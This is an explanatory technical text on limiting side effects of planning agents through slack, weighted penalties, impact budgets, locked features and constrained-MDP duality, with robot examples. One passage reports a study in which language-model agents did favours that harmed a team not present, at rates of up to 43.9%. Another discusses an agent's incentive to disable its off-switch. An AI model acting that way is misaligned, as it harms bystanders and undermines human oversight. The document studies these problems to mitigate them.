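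Saisubramanian and colleagues used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to generalise from this feedback. They compared the results with those of an agent that received no feedback and an "oracle" that was given every penalty in advance.

When the side effects were avoidable, corrections needed the fewest samples. Random queries and strict approval greatly reduced the average penalty with 500 samples. Lenient approval did worse because it left out the mild side effects. Demonstrations were better than no feedback, but more of them didn't always help. One reason is that a person may demonstrate a route that avoids side effects but loses more than the slack allows. The agent then learns that its own route is bad but can't take the better one.

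During exploration, the agent took a random action with a probability of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and otherwise followed its usual policy. All three settings mostly yielded data from states near its usual route, while random queries covered much more of the state space. Exploration was still often enough, because the states near the usual route are the ones the agent needs for its task. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) later studied how to choose what to ask people, and reports that its method reduced both avoidable and unavoidable side effects in four simulated domains with few samples.

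Even a lot of feedback helps little if the agent can't perceive what makes an action harmful. When Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the type of surface from the features used for learning, the robot could learn only from whether it was pushing the box. It couldn't detect why the same push was harmful on some occasions and harmless on others, and its performance suffered. The driving agent had the same problem without information about puddles and pedestrians.

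The 2020 experiments varied the slack from 40% to 100% of the estimate, using 7,000 queries for human feedback and 100 episodes of exploration. The average penalty tended to fall as the slack rose, while the cost of the task changed very little. Some kinds of feedback gave the same results at every slack, since an agent that hasn't learned which actions are harmful can't use extra slack to avoid them. The experiments didn't test slack above the estimate, so they don't show whether more would have reduced the penalties further.

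When side effects are unavoidable, the algorithm returns an infinite slack, so the researchers set the slack to 15% of the expected task cost, in line with typical estimates for avoidable side effects. Most kinds of feedback still reduced the penalty. Strict approval did worse than before, because an agent that can't avoid harm needs to distinguish a penalty of 5 from a penalty of 10. The evidence comes mainly from box-pushing. The 2020 paper mentions similar results for driving, but Saisubramanian and colleagues say in 2022 that the driving problem has no unavoidable side effects, because the car can always slow down.

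If a rug covers the whole floor, the robot can't move the box without dirtying the rug, but the owner can roll it up. The 2022 paper calls such changes environment shaping. The robot shows a person some sample runs of its best plan, and the person estimates the side effects. If these exceed a set tolerance, the person tries out changes to the room and keeps one that reduces the harm while still letting the robot finish its task within its slack. The person rates each change by the reduction in the side-effect penalty minus the effort of making the change. This again requires a common unit, now for dirt and the owner's effort instead of dirt and the robot's time.

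### The comparison with a weighted penalty

Saisubramanian and colleagues also compared slack with a weighted penalty adapted from Krakovna and colleagues, with β as the penalty weight.

The experiments used β = 0.8, which gave the best trade-off in training among the values tried from 0.1 to 0.9. With a side-effect model learned from random queries, the weighted penalty did poorly however many queries the agent made. With a perfect model, it did much better and sometimes matched the oracle.

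The second result matters most for choosing between the rules. It means that in some of these problems a weight of 0.8 was enough to select a plan with about as few side effects as the best available, so the weighted penalty itself didn't prevent the agent from choosing such a plan. The first result is harder to interpret, because the agent with slack did well when it learned from the same kind of queries.

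One possible explanation is that the weighted penalty depends more on the size of the predictions. If the learned model predicts half the true penalty everywhere, an agent with slack makes the same choices as before, but the weighted agent acts as if β had been cut from 0.8 to 0.4. This can't easily explain why more queries didn't help, though. In box-pushing, the model's only two features were whether the robot was pushing the box and which of three surfaces it was on. With thousands of exact answers about six combinations, the learned model should have been nearly perfect. Neither paper explains the difference.

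The comparison was also uneven. The algorithm chose a slack meant to be just large enough to avoid all side effects, while β had to stay below 1. Saisubramanian and colleagues chose this range because the task has priority, but a weight below 1 doesn't give it priority. At β = 0.8, the robot will take up to 4 extra units of time to avoid a mild side effect and up to 8 to avoid a severe one. If a clean route adds more time than that, the robot will dirty the rug, which a larger weight would have prevented.

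A fairer test would give both rules the same side-effect model, try a wide range of weights and slacks, and compare side effects at equal task performance. The published results support using feedback to learn about side effects, but they don't show that slack works better than a well-chosen weight would with the same feedback.

### Side effects that depend on history

A passenger may not mind if a car splashes through one puddle but may object if it splashes through puddles all the way to work. The harm of each splash depends on the earlier ones, so a fixed penalty per action cannot represent it. The designer could add a count of past splashes to the state, but doing this for every possible side effect can make the planning problem too large to solve.

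Srivastava and colleagues used a finite state controller, a small machine with a few internal nodes, to keep track of the relevant history. After each action, the controller moves to another node or stays where it is, depending on a few features such as high speed or a nearby pedestrian, so the current node summarizes the run so far. At the end of the run, the controller predicts whether the side effects were absent, mild or severe. It learns from complete runs that people have labelled with these categories, so nobody has to identify which action caused the side effects.

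In the box-pushing problem, a side effect was mild if the robot dirtied up to a quarter of the rug and severe if it dirtied more. A controller with eight nodes, trained on 75 runs, classified 91.4% of 305 new runs correctly. In the driving problem, a controller with seven nodes, trained on 300 runs, was correct about 89% of the time.

The planner then treats each pair of a controller node and an ordinary state as a single state, and solves a constrained MDP:

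$$\max_\pi\;J_{\text{task}}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{\text{task}}(\pi)\ge V^*-\zeta,\qquad F_c(\pi)\le\alpha_c\ \text{ for each category } c$$

Here ζ is the slack over the whole run, F_c is the expected discounted number of side effects in category c (such as mild or severe), and α_c is the limit on F_c. The limits apply to the controller's predictions, so they are only as reliable as those predictions.

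The slack in this problem works differently from the slack rule. The agent maximises task return within the limits on side effects, so the slack determines only whether the best plan is acceptable, not which plan is best. With all limits set to zero, the planner found no solution for box-pushing at a slack of 15%, but found a plan without any side effects at 20% and 25%. An agent following the slack rule would have returned a plan even at 15%, choosing the least harmful one within the allowance. In the driving problem, the planner avoided all history-dependent side effects at all three slacks.

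### Several agents

Robots that are harmless individually can cause side effects together. One robot carrying a large shelf through a narrow corridor leaves room for people to pass, but several may block the corridor. Each robot can plan its own task independently, but the side-effect penalty depends on what all the robots do.

In *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024), each robot learned the value of its actions for its own task and discarded those outside its local slack. Neighbouring robots then chose together from the remaining actions to minimise their joint penalty. The algorithm for estimating slack doesn't apply to multiple robots, because a side effect that one robot can't avoid alone may be avoidable if another robot waits, and it isn't clear how to divide a shared slack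 among them.

Choudhury and colleagues tried a range of slacks and found that the robots used far less than they were allowed. With six robots pushing boxes, coordination removed about 60% of the side effects, while the task value stayed at or above 90% of the original even at the largest slack. In a problem with five painting robots, the new method did better than one without communication only when the slack was above 40% of the task value, yet the robots gave up less than 5% of that value. Choudhury and colleagues attribute the gap to the conservative formula for local slack. A designer who uses this formula can't use the stated slack to predict the loss. In a larger problem with seven robots, the side effects fell by 90%, but the robots used about 36% of their slack on average.

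Coordinating every choice becomes too expensive for large teams. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, instead divide the joint penalty into a separate penalty for each robot, after which the robots can plan alone. For each robot i, a central monitor asks how low the joint penalty R could have been if only the features under that robot's control had been different, such as the size of the shelf it carries. If this lowest value is R_i^min, and R_max is the largest possible joint penalty, the robot's share is

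$$B_i=\frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}\,R,\qquad b_i=\tfrac12\big(R_{\max}+\epsilon+R-R_i^{\min}\big)$$

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose two robots incur the maximum penalty of 10. The first could have reduced it to 4 by carrying a smaller shelf, and the second could have done nothing about it. Ignoring ε, b is 8 for the first robot and 5 for the second, so their shares are about 6.2 and 3.8. The robot that could have helped gets more of the blame, but the formula still penalizes the other one.

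Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested the method in three simulated settings with up to 100 robots. It reduced the penalty more than the alternatives did, even though only half of the robots changed their policies. They also tried it on two real robots whose routes made some side effects inevitable. With the method, the robots spent 10.33% of their encounters in harmful states, compared with 40.33% when they ignored side effects and 46.83% under a rival method that adds the task reward and the side-effect penalty with fixed coefficients. Rustagi and Saisubramanian explain that the joint penalty is smaller with fewer robots, which makes each one less cautious. A designer who set the coefficients for a large team would therefore have to change them for a small one.

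Information about who caused what also helps agents built on language models. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied agents that do each other favours which may harm a team that isn't present. A penalty for harmful favours made cooperation safer, but partly by reducing it. Automatic reports of downstream errors reduced harmful favours from 43.9% to 25.5% when they listed the recently edited files, and to 20.7% when they identified the code that had broken the tests. The overall rate of favours rose from 77.5% to 82.5% and 87%, respectively.

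### Priorities that change with context

All these methods for robots rank the task first everywhere, but a designer may want another objective to come first in some places. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) describes an underwater robot that collects chemical samples. Delivering the samples normally comes first, but avoiding damage to coral takes priority when the robot carries a sample near it, and saving the battery takes priority in eddy currents. Where these contexts overlap, the highest-ranked one sets the priorities, and coral ranks highest.

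The LMDP of Wray and colleagues already allowed the order of objectives to differ between parts of the state space, but combining different orders can produce a plan that never reaches the goal. For example, the coral policy may send the robot back into open water, where the task policy sends it towards the coral again. Rustagi and colleagues first plan for each context as if it applied everywhere, then combine the plans and check whether the robot can reach the goal from every state. If it can't, they plan again for the lowest-ranked context involved and any ranked below it, keeping the actions in higher-ranked contexts fixed. If that fails, they also replan for the next context up, and so on.

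In the underwater problem, the combined plan reached the goal in 88.4% of trials without these repairs and in all trials with them. An adaptation of the original LMDP method reached it in 39.2% of trials. The repaired plans also reached the goal in every trial of a warehouse problem and a taxi problem. The procedure relies on the assumption that some plan can reach the goal from every state while respecting the ranking of contexts.

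The agent also needs to know which context applies in each state. When Rustagi and colleagues had the agent infer this from ten expert runs, it reached the goal in about 97% of trials underwater and 96% in the warehouse, but in only 63% of the taxi trials. The agent had assigned some states to the wrong context, so it followed the wrong order of priorities there. *Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, 2025) lists two harder cases as open problems: contexts that change over time and are only partly observable, and teams whose members follow different priorities and interfere with each other.

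## Capping total side effects with an impact budget

An impact budget swaps the roles that the two objectives have under slack. The designer limits the side-effect cost to B, and the agent earns as much task return as it can within that limit:

$$\max_\pi \; J_{\text{task}}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{\text{side}}(\pi)\le B$$

If the box-moving robot has to settle on a single plan, its choice depends on B as follows.

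| Budget B | Plans within the budget | Choice | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Wait | Wait | 0 |
| 1 to below 4 | Wait, Detour | Detour | 6 |
| 4 to below 6 | Wait, Detour, Edge | Edge | 7 |
| 6 or more | All four | Straight | 10 |

The designer sets B in the units of the side-effect measure. Doubling every task reward, or measuring time in minutes instead of seconds, doesn't change the robot's choices, because only the ranking of the four task returns matters. If every side-effect score doubles, B has to double too.

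With B = 1, the robot takes Detour. Once the sofa from the earlier examples blocks that route, neither Edge nor Straight fits the budget, so the robot waits. The sofa now reduces the task return from 6 to zero instead of affecting the rug, and the side-effect cost never exceeds 1.

The robot also gains nothing by leaving part of its budget unused. With B = 4, it takes Edge, which adds 3 units of dirt for one more point of task return, and it would do the same for a hundredth of a point. If two plans within the budget had the same task return, the rule would not favour the cleaner one. A designer can break such ties in favour of the cleaner plan, but the robot would still use its budget for tiny gains in task return.

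*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early paper in the field, suggests giving an agent either a preference for reaching its goals with minimal side effects or a limited "budget" of impact. It also suggests that a designer may really want the agent to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment", or to perform it while avoiding side effects as far as possible. The first is close to a budget, and the second is closer to slack.

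### How strict the cap is

The budget rule is a constrained MDP. Pineda and colleagues used the same kind of problem for slack, but with the optimized total and the limited total swapped. The standard reference, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999), covers a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput.

In the standard form, the limit applies to the average over runs. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) notes that policies in this setting may use the full history and choose at random. In an ordinary MDP, neither helps, because some deterministic policy that looks only at the current state is best from every starting state. With a budget, choosing at random can help. Suppose B = 3. If the robot must follow the same plan in every run, it takes Detour and earns 6. If it takes Detour in 60% of runs and Straight in 40%,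 it averages a side-effect cost of exactly 3 and a task return of 7.6.

With a single budget, the agent has to randomise in at most one state, between two actions. This follows from *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, which proves that if at least one policy satisfies all M constraints, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one.

However, 40% of the runs now have side effects totalling 6, twice the budget. An owner who meant "never more than 3" needs a stricter cap. If C is the total side effects of one run and B is the budget, the designer can limit the average of C, limit the probability that C exceeds B, or require C to stay within B in every run. With B = 3, the robot's best behaviour differs under each limit.

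| Cap | Condition | Best behaviour | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|
| On average | E[C] ≤ 3 | Straight in 40% of runs, otherwise Detour | 7.6 |
| With 90% probability | P(C ≤ 3) ≥ 0.9 | Straight in 10% of runs, otherwise Detour | 6.4 |
| In every run | P(C ≤ 3) = 1 | Always Detour | 6 |

A cap on the average impact per run also limits how often extreme runs can occur. Since a run's measured impact is never negative, an average of at most B means that at most one run in k can have an impact of k times B or more. For example, a designer who wants no more than 1% of runs to reach an impact of 100 can cap the average at 1. This cap may be stricter than necessary, because the true share of such runs may be much lower than 1%.

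A cap with a stated probability limits how often the agent exceeds the budget, but not by how much. If Straight's side effects totaled 600, the robot could still take it in one run out of ten under the 90% cap, and the average total would be about 61. The cap on expected side effects would allow Straight in only about one run in 300.

Probability limits are also harder to plan with. An expected total is a sum over steps, so an agent can account for each step separately, but whether a run exceeds its limit depends on the whole run. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain et al., 2019) requires an agent to stay within a safe set of states with high probability. Paternain and colleagues find no straightforward way to optimise a policy under that condition, so they replace it with a relaxed version.

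Per-run limits have a long history too. *Multichain Markov decision processes with a sample path constraint* (1991) studies a controller whose long-run average cost must stay below a given value with probability one. This would be a poor limit for most side effects, because a robot that breaks one vase and then works harmlessly forever has a long-run average cost of zero. The designer needs to cap the total instead.

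### Keeping track of the remaining budget

To obey a per-run cap, the agent has to track how much of the budget it has left. Two robots in the same place may need to act differently if one has already dirtied the rug. The standard solution is to include the remaining budget in the state, so that the policy can depend on it.

Mguni, Sootla and colleagues (2022), in *Timing Is Everything*, limit an agent to n interventions. A counter z starts at n and falls by one with each intervention. As long as z is zero or more, the agent receives its ordinary reward. Once z is negative, it receives a large penalty, −Δ, at every step. With z added to the state, the problem is still an MDP, so methods for ordinary MDPs can solve it, and if Δ is large enough, the agent stays within the limit with probability one. However, adding z multiplies the number of states, so a map with 3,600 states and 100 possible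 budget levels becomes one with 360,000 states.

Doing nothing uses none of the budget in this setting, so the agent can always avoid exceeding the budget by not intervening. Other side effects can be harder to stop. Suppose the robot has 3 units left, and pushing the box onto a rug uses 1. If every way off the rug uses at least 4 more, the first push commits the robot to using at least 5 in total. The robot therefore has to rule out the push in advance, even though the push alone would fit within the budget.

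Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, remove such actions by looking ahead. They first ignore the task and calculate Q*_c(s, a), the lowest expected side-effect cost that the agent can achieve if it takes action a in state s, including the cost of a itself. An agent with b units left may then choose only from the actions

$$A(s,b)=\{a : Q_c^*(s,a)\le b\}$$

After each action, it updates the remaining budget:

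$$b'=\frac{b-c(s,a)}{\gamma}$$

The division by γ adjusts for discounting, since the same budget covers slightly more of a later cost.

This works when the agent can predict exactly what each action will do, but when outcomes are random, the agent can end up with no action that stays within its budget. Suppose the robot has 3 units of impact left and can push the box through a narrow gap. Half the time the box slides through without damage, and half the time it sticks, and getting it out uses at least 5 units. The expected impact can be as low as 2.5 units, so the robot may try the gap. If the box sticks, the robot can't get it out without exceeding its budget.

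Brahmanage and Kumar deal with this by changing the update. If V*_c(s′) is the lowest expected cost from the next state s′ onwards, the new budget is

$$b'=V_c^*(s')+\frac{b-Q_c^*(s,a)}{\gamma}$$

Before trying the gap, the robot had 0.5 units more budget than it expected to need. Ignoring discounting, it now gets a budget of 5.5 if the box sticks and 0.5 if it doesn't, so the average is still 3. The agent always has an action that fits its remaining budget, and its expected total impact stays within the original budget. However, the method may exclude some policies that satisfy a cap on expected impact. In a grid world where the researchers could calculate the best policy exactly, the method earned slightly less reward than that policy when the agent's moves were unreliable, and the difference disappeared as the moves became more reliable.

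The new update gives up the per-run cap, however, since a run in which the box sticks costs at least 5. To keep the cap in every run, the agent has to plan for the worst outcome of each action instead of the average:

$$W(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma\max_{s':\,P(s'\mid s,a)>0}\;\min_{a'}W(s',a')$$

The agent then takes only actions with W(s, a) ≤ b, and it can subtract impacts from the budget in the simple way. W is at least 5 for the gap, so the robot doesn't try it. But an outcome counts in full no matter how unlikely it is. If every movement had a one-in-a-million chance of causing damage worth more than B, the robot could not move.

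### When no plan fits the budget

A budget may be too small for the task. When the budget B caps expected side effects, Brahmanage and Kumar require it to be at least the lowest expected side-effect cost that any policy can achieve from the start. In their grid world, no policy met the budget once the agent's moves became too unreliable, so the exact solver returned no policy.

With impact measures, a budget that is too small can be harder to notice. A measure that compares the world with an inaction baseline assigns zero impact to doing nothing, so some policy always fits the budget. If the box-moving robot has a budget of 0.5, the solver returns Wait as the best plan, and the box stays where it is. To detect the problem, the designer has to add a minimum task return. If that minimum is 6, no policy can meet it within a budget of 0.5, and the solver can report this.

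The designer then has to decide what the agent should do, since a formula for the budget doesn't settle this. The agent can stop and ask for a larger budget, which keeps side effects under control but requires someone to answer. Or it can do the task with as few side effects as possible, which means abandoning the cap and switching to something like the slack rule.

Not starting a task is also easier than stopping partway through. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* points out that a robot carrying a heavy box may be far from passive if it suddenly stops acting. If it uses up its impact budget halfway across the room, it may have none left for putting the box down safely. A robot that plans ahead avoids this if its side-effect model includes the effects of stopping, because it then reserves enough of its budget to finish.

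### A penalty that works as a cap

Turner's first version of attainable utility preservation, in *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), combined a penalty with an impact budget. The agent's utility for a whole history h, written u(h), lies between 0 and 1. As in the later version, each action incurs a penalty for changing how well the agent could achieve a set of goals. The agent maximises

$$u(h)-\sum_t\frac{\text{Penalty}(a_t)}{N\cdot I}$$

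Here I is the penalty for a small reference action, such as signalling a device to make one paperclip with a tiny amount of energy. N is the number of impacts of this size that the designer allows. The reference action lets the designer think about the budget in paperclips instead of abstract units.

If the agent does nothing, its utility is at least 0 and its penalty is 0, so its score is at least 0. Utility is at most 1, so a plan whose total scaled penalty, p, is above 1 scores at most 1 − p, which is negative. The agent never chooses such a plan because doing nothing scores higher. The total unscaled penalty that the agent expects from its chosen plan is therefore at most N·I.

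In one of Turner's examples, N is 1 and I is 0.5. The agent wants paint on the floor, and the measure tracks four goals: a painted floor, an unpainted floor, being in a closet and being outside it. Knocking over a paint bucket rules out only the unpainted floor. The penalty is 1/4, or 0.5 after scaling, so the plan scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the agent carries it out. Entering the closet through its one-way door would rule out two goals, so its scaled penalty would be 1, and it would add no utility.

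In another example, the agent believes that a person is 95% likely to try to switch it off. Because the measure penalizes gains in ability, disabling the off-switch has a scaled penalty of 1.9, which no utility between 0 and 1 can offset. Turner also uses the threshold to veto any action that the agent expects to increase I, by giving it a penalty of 1.01, because a larger I would loosen the budget. If I is zero, every action except doing nothing gets this penalty, and the agent stops.

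The same reasoning applies to any weighted penalty on a task with a limited return. If no plan can return more than M points above doing nothing, and doing nothing scores zero for side effects, an agent with penalty weight λ never chooses a plan with a side-effect score above M/λ. For the box-moving robot, M is 10, so λ = 1 gives a cap of 10. The earlier objection that a fixed weight allows any amount of side effects therefore applies only when the task return has no upper limit.

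The agent's actual side effects can be well below the cap, though. At λ = 1, the robot takes Detour, which has a side-effect cost of 1. The penalty also affects plans below the cap, so Turner's agent would reject a plan with a utility of 0.6 and a scaled penalty of 0.7. An agent under the budget rule with the same cap could choose that plan.

Capping the penalty for each plan doesn't cap the total across all the agent's plans. Suppose pressing a button has a scaled penalty of 0.1, and the agent expects 0.5 of utility from it, so no single plan includes more than five presses. If the button keeps failing, the agent makes a new plan each time without counting earlier penalties, and it may keep pressing indefinitely. Turner proposes subtracting past penalties from the score of every plan that involves acting, but not from the score of doing nothing. Once past penalties add up to more than 1,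 any further action scores below zero, so the agent stops until the total resets.

The agent can't recover any budget it has used. Each action adds an absolute value to the total, so later actions can't reduce it, and mopping up spilled paint can even add a second penalty.

### Locked features

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) avoids putting numbers on side effects. It describes the world as a list of features, such as whether a door is open, whether a carpet is clean and where each box stands. The robot knows it may change some features (free) and must not change others (locked). It treats the rest as locked until a person releases them.

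The planner is a linear program like the one for slack. It maximises task return while requiring zero expected visits to any state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value. This gives those features a budget of zero and the free ones an unlimited budget. The number of visits is never negative, so it can average zero only if it is zero in practically every run. The cap on expected visits is therefore also a per-run cap.

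Locking by default protects people who forget to mention something. If nobody tells the robot about the rug, the rug still stays clean, provided the robot's model includes it. Locking would not help in the example from Saisubramanian and colleagues, because the designers left the rug out of the robot's model.

Locks are also crude, because a speck of dirt breaks the rule as much as a ruined carpet does. Zhang and colleagues discuss finer permissions, such as letting the robot open a door if it closes it by the end. They also assume that only the robot changes features. Without that assumption, a person could put the robot in a forbidden state by opening a door the robot must leave closed, which resembles the earlier problems with the starting-state baseline.

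When too many features are locked, the robot needs to ask for permission. In the main example, it has to turn off a switch on the far side of a building. The fastest route crosses a carpet, and the others involve opening a door and sometimes moving a box. The robot first works out which unknown features could matter. A feature could matter if the robot's best plan would change it under some combination of answers. One of the doors and one of the boxes never matter, so the robot doesn't ask about them.

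If the robot already has a safe plan and may ask only one question, about k features, it chooses the question by minimax regret. The regret of a question is how much better the robot could have done by asking a different one. The robot finds each question's largest regret over all possible permissions and asks the question whose largest regret is smallest.

For the box-moving robot, suppose Detour dirties only a corner of the rug, Edge only the border, and Straight only the middle. All three parts are unknown, and the robot may ask about one. If it asks about the corner or the border, the worst case is that only the middle was free. Asking about the middle would have led to a return of 10, but the robot has to wait and earns 0, so the regret is 10. If it asks about the middle, the worst case is that only the border was free, and the regret is 7. It therefore asks about the middle, even if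 the owner is almost certain to refuse, because the method ignores how likely each answer is.

In 1,500 simulated rooms with ten carpets each, Zhang and colleagues' algorithm found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, with much less computation. A simpler method that built up the question one step at a time did nearly as well for small k but did comparatively worse as k grew.

In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) consider robots that start without a safe plan for the task. A robot that stood still would change nothing, so they require a minimum expected number of visits to the goal. The robot then asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists, in which case it stops and tells the person that it can't reach the goal safely.

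The order of the questions affects how many the robot has to ask. Suppose one plan changes features 1 and 2, and another changes features 1 and 3. Feature 1 is free with probability 0.5, and features 2 and 3 are each free with probability 0.6. A robot that starts with feature 2 or 3, because they are more likely to be free, asks 2.24 questions on average. Starting with feature 1 reduces the average to 1.7, because a single refusal rules out both plans.

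Calculating the best order of questions exactly took about 41 seconds per question in rooms with 14 carpets. Zhang and colleagues proposed faster methods that needed close to the minimum number of questions. These methods favour questions likely to help prove either that a safe plan exists or that none does. When an action can go wrong by chance, a limit of exactly zero may rule out every plan. A designer could instead use an ordinary impact budget by capping the expected time in unsafe states, an option Zhang and colleagues mention.

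Saisubramanian and colleagues object that stopping when side effects are unavoidable is unsuitable for a robot that people expect to finish the task with as little harm as possible. This is a fair complaint if the robot would only dirty a rug slightly, since most owners would rather have the box moved. But if it would break a priceless vase, the owner may well prefer that it stop, and can still release the lock after hearing why.

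## When a weight, a slack and a budget select the same policy

With a weight of 1, a slack of 4 or a budget of 1, the box-moving robot takes Detour. A graph with side-effect cost on the horizontal axis and task return on the vertical axis shows why the three rules often agree and where they have to differ. Wait is at (0, 0), Detour at (1, 6), Edge at (4, 7) and Straight at (6, 10). Better plans lie higher and further to the left.

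A plan is efficient if no other plan beats it on one objective without being worse on the other. All four plans are efficient, because each plan that returns more also causes more side effects. A fifth plan with a return of 5 and side effects of 2 would not be efficient, because Detour has a higher return and smaller side effects.

With suitable tie-breaking, all three rules select an efficient plan. If an agent with a budget picked an inefficient plan, some other plan would be at least as good on both objectives and better on one. That plan would also fit the budget, so the agent would have picked it instead, as long as ties on task return go to the plan with less impact. Under slack, ties on impact must go to the plan with the higher task return. A weight above zero needs no tie-breaking rule, because an inefficient plan always scores lower than the plan that beats it.

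Conversely, every efficient plan is the choice under some slack and some budget. If an efficient plan has task return T and side-effect cost C, a budget of C selects it, because the plan would not be efficient if another plan within that budget returned more than T. A slack of V* − T selects it for a similar reason. Edge is therefore the choice at a budget of 4 or a slack of 3, but the robot does not take it at any weight.

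| Plan | Weight λ | Slack δ | Budget B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Above 6 | 10 or more | Below 1 |
| Detour | 0.8 to 6 | 4 to below 10 | 1 to below 4 |
| Edge | None | 3 to below 4 | 4 to below 6 |
| Straight | Below 0.8 | Below 3 | 6 or more |

These matches hold only while the room stays the same, as the earlier sofa examples show. To find them, a designer must first work out each plan's return and impact.

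### Plans below the hull

On the graph, all plans with the same weighted score lie on a straight line with slope λ. Maximising the score means sliding this line up, without tilting it, to the highest position where it still touches a plan.

A string pulled tight over the tops of the four points would run from Wait to Detour to Straight, passing above Edge. At a side-effect cost of 4, the string is at 8.4, while Edge returns only 7. The string is the upper part of the points' convex hull. Whatever the slope of the rising line, the last plan it touches is one that the string also touches, so it never stops at Edge. A designer who missed Detour could find it by trying more weights, but no weight would select Edge.

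Ramirez and colleagues give an extreme case, in which a learner chooses a number x between 0 and π/2. Its loss is cos x, and a constraint limits sin x. With a limit of 0.6, the best possible loss is 0.8. If the designer instead adds sin x to the loss with a weight below 1, the learner chooses x = π/2, where sin x is 1, above the limit. With a weight above 1, it chooses x = 0, where the loss is 1. Every value of x is efficient, but no weight makes the learner choose a value between the two ends. Ramirez and colleagues add that a designer can't easily check for this problem in advance, because doing so requires knowing the trade-off curve near the limit, which means solving the constrained problem first.

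### Choosing between plans at random

Edge is no longer efficient if the robot may choose between plans at random. If it takes Straight in a quarter of its runs and Detour in the rest, its average task return is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7, the same as Edge's, but its average side-effect cost is 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 1 = 2.25, compared with 4 for Edge. If it takes Straight in 60% of runs, it matches Edge's side-effect cost and its average return rises to 8.4. Randomising lets the robot reach every point on the line between Straight and Detour, and Edge lies below that line.

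However, a quarter of the runs in the first mixture have side effects of 6 units, more than Edge ever produces. If the owner cares about the dirt that builds up over a year, the average matters, and the mixture is clearly better, with about 225 units in a hundred runs instead of 400. But an owner who can't tolerate more than 4 units on any one day can't accept the mixture. A per-run cap of 4 rules it out, because every plan in a mixture has to fit the cap by itself, and Edge is the best choice again. So an owner can have a good reason to want a plan that no weight selects.

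Miura and colleagues show with an even smaller example that the best policy under slack may have to be random. An agent can reach its goal by two paths. The upper path costs 0 on the first objective and 1 on the second, and the lower path costs 1 and 0. With a slack of 0.3 on the first objective, the agent can take the lower path 30% of the time, which reduces its expected second cost to 0.7. An agent that always takes the same path has to take the upper one, at a second cost of 1. With a weighted sum, the agent prefers the upper path when the weight on the second cost is below 1 and the lower path when it is above 1. At exactly 1, every mixture of the two paths has the same weighted sum, so there is no reason to choose the 30% mixture over any other.

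Ruling out random choices can greatly reduce the reward an agent earns. In an example from *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, an agent has a main reward and a second reward that must average at least zero. It starts on the left or the right, and only its first step counts. On the right, it earns 1 on both rewards. On the left, it can stay and earn nothing, or move right and earn 1 on the main reward and −1 on the second. If the agent starts on the left 60% of the time, always moving right from there breaks the limit, and always staying there earns an average main reward of 0.4. Moving right with probability 2/3 raises that average to 0.8 and just meets the limit.

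The same post acknowledges that it is hard to get people to accept random policies. If a website chooses at random what each customer sees, people will ask who is accountable and why they got a particular result. A designer can make the choices reproducible with controlled pseudorandom numbers, but the owner of a stained rug still wouldn't know why the robot went straight across it today.

### Duality and the price of a tighter cap

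Weights and caps also select more similar policies when the agent may choose actions at random. In a finite MDP, each policy's task return and side-effect cost are weighted sums of its expected visits to each state-action pair, which are the unknowns in the linear program for slack. With random choices allowed, the points the agent can reach on the graph therefore fill a polygon. Its corners are all deterministic policies, and the string forms its upper edge.

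With a budget of 3, the best policy is the point on this edge where the side-effect cost is 3, which is the earlier mixture of Straight and Detour that returns 7.6. The edge has a slope of 0.8 between Detour and Straight, so a line with that slope touches the polygon along that whole stretch. Every policy on the stretch, including the budget's best one, therefore ties for the highest weighted score at λ = 0.8.

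The same result follows from a calculation known as duality. For any weight, take the policy with the highest weighted score and credit the agent for the budget:

$$d(\lambda)=\max_\pi\;J_{\text{task}}(\pi)-\lambda\big(J_{\text{side}}(\pi)-B\big)$$

A policy within the budget has a side-effect cost of at most B, so the second term never lowers its score. The best return within the budget is therefore at most d(λ) for every λ ≥ 0. With B = 3, d is 10 at λ = 0, 8.5 at λ = 0.5, 7.6 at λ = 0.8 and 8 at λ = 1. The lowest of these upper bounds, 7.6, equals the best mixture's return.

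*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) builds on a proof that the best return within a budget always equals the lowest bound when policies may randomise. If the robot must stick to one plan, the two can differ. With a budget of 3, its best return is 6, while the lowest bound is still 7.6. The weight that gives the lowest bound is the Lagrange multiplier, usually written λ*. The same argument applies to slack, with the objectives swapped. A slack of 3 selects the mixture that takes Straight in a quarter of runs. This mixture lies on the same stretch of the edge and also has the highest score at λ = 0.8.

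Using λ* as a penalty weight often fails to produce the best policy under the budget, because that policy ties with many others. At λ = 0.8, Detour scores 6 − 0.8 = 5.2, Straight scores 10 − 4.8 = 5.2, and every mixture of the two also scores 5.2. An ordinary solver may return Straight, which uses twice the budget. With λ slightly above 0.8, the robot always takes Detour and leaves most of the budget unused.

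Such ties are unavoidable whenever the best policy has to be random. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic policy among its best ones, so at λ* some deterministic policy scores as well as the random one, as does every mixture of the two. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice does equally well on average whatever she plays, but only the even mixture keeps Bob from changing his strategy to exploit her. Similarly, the designer needs a policy that both scores best at λ* and meets the budget.

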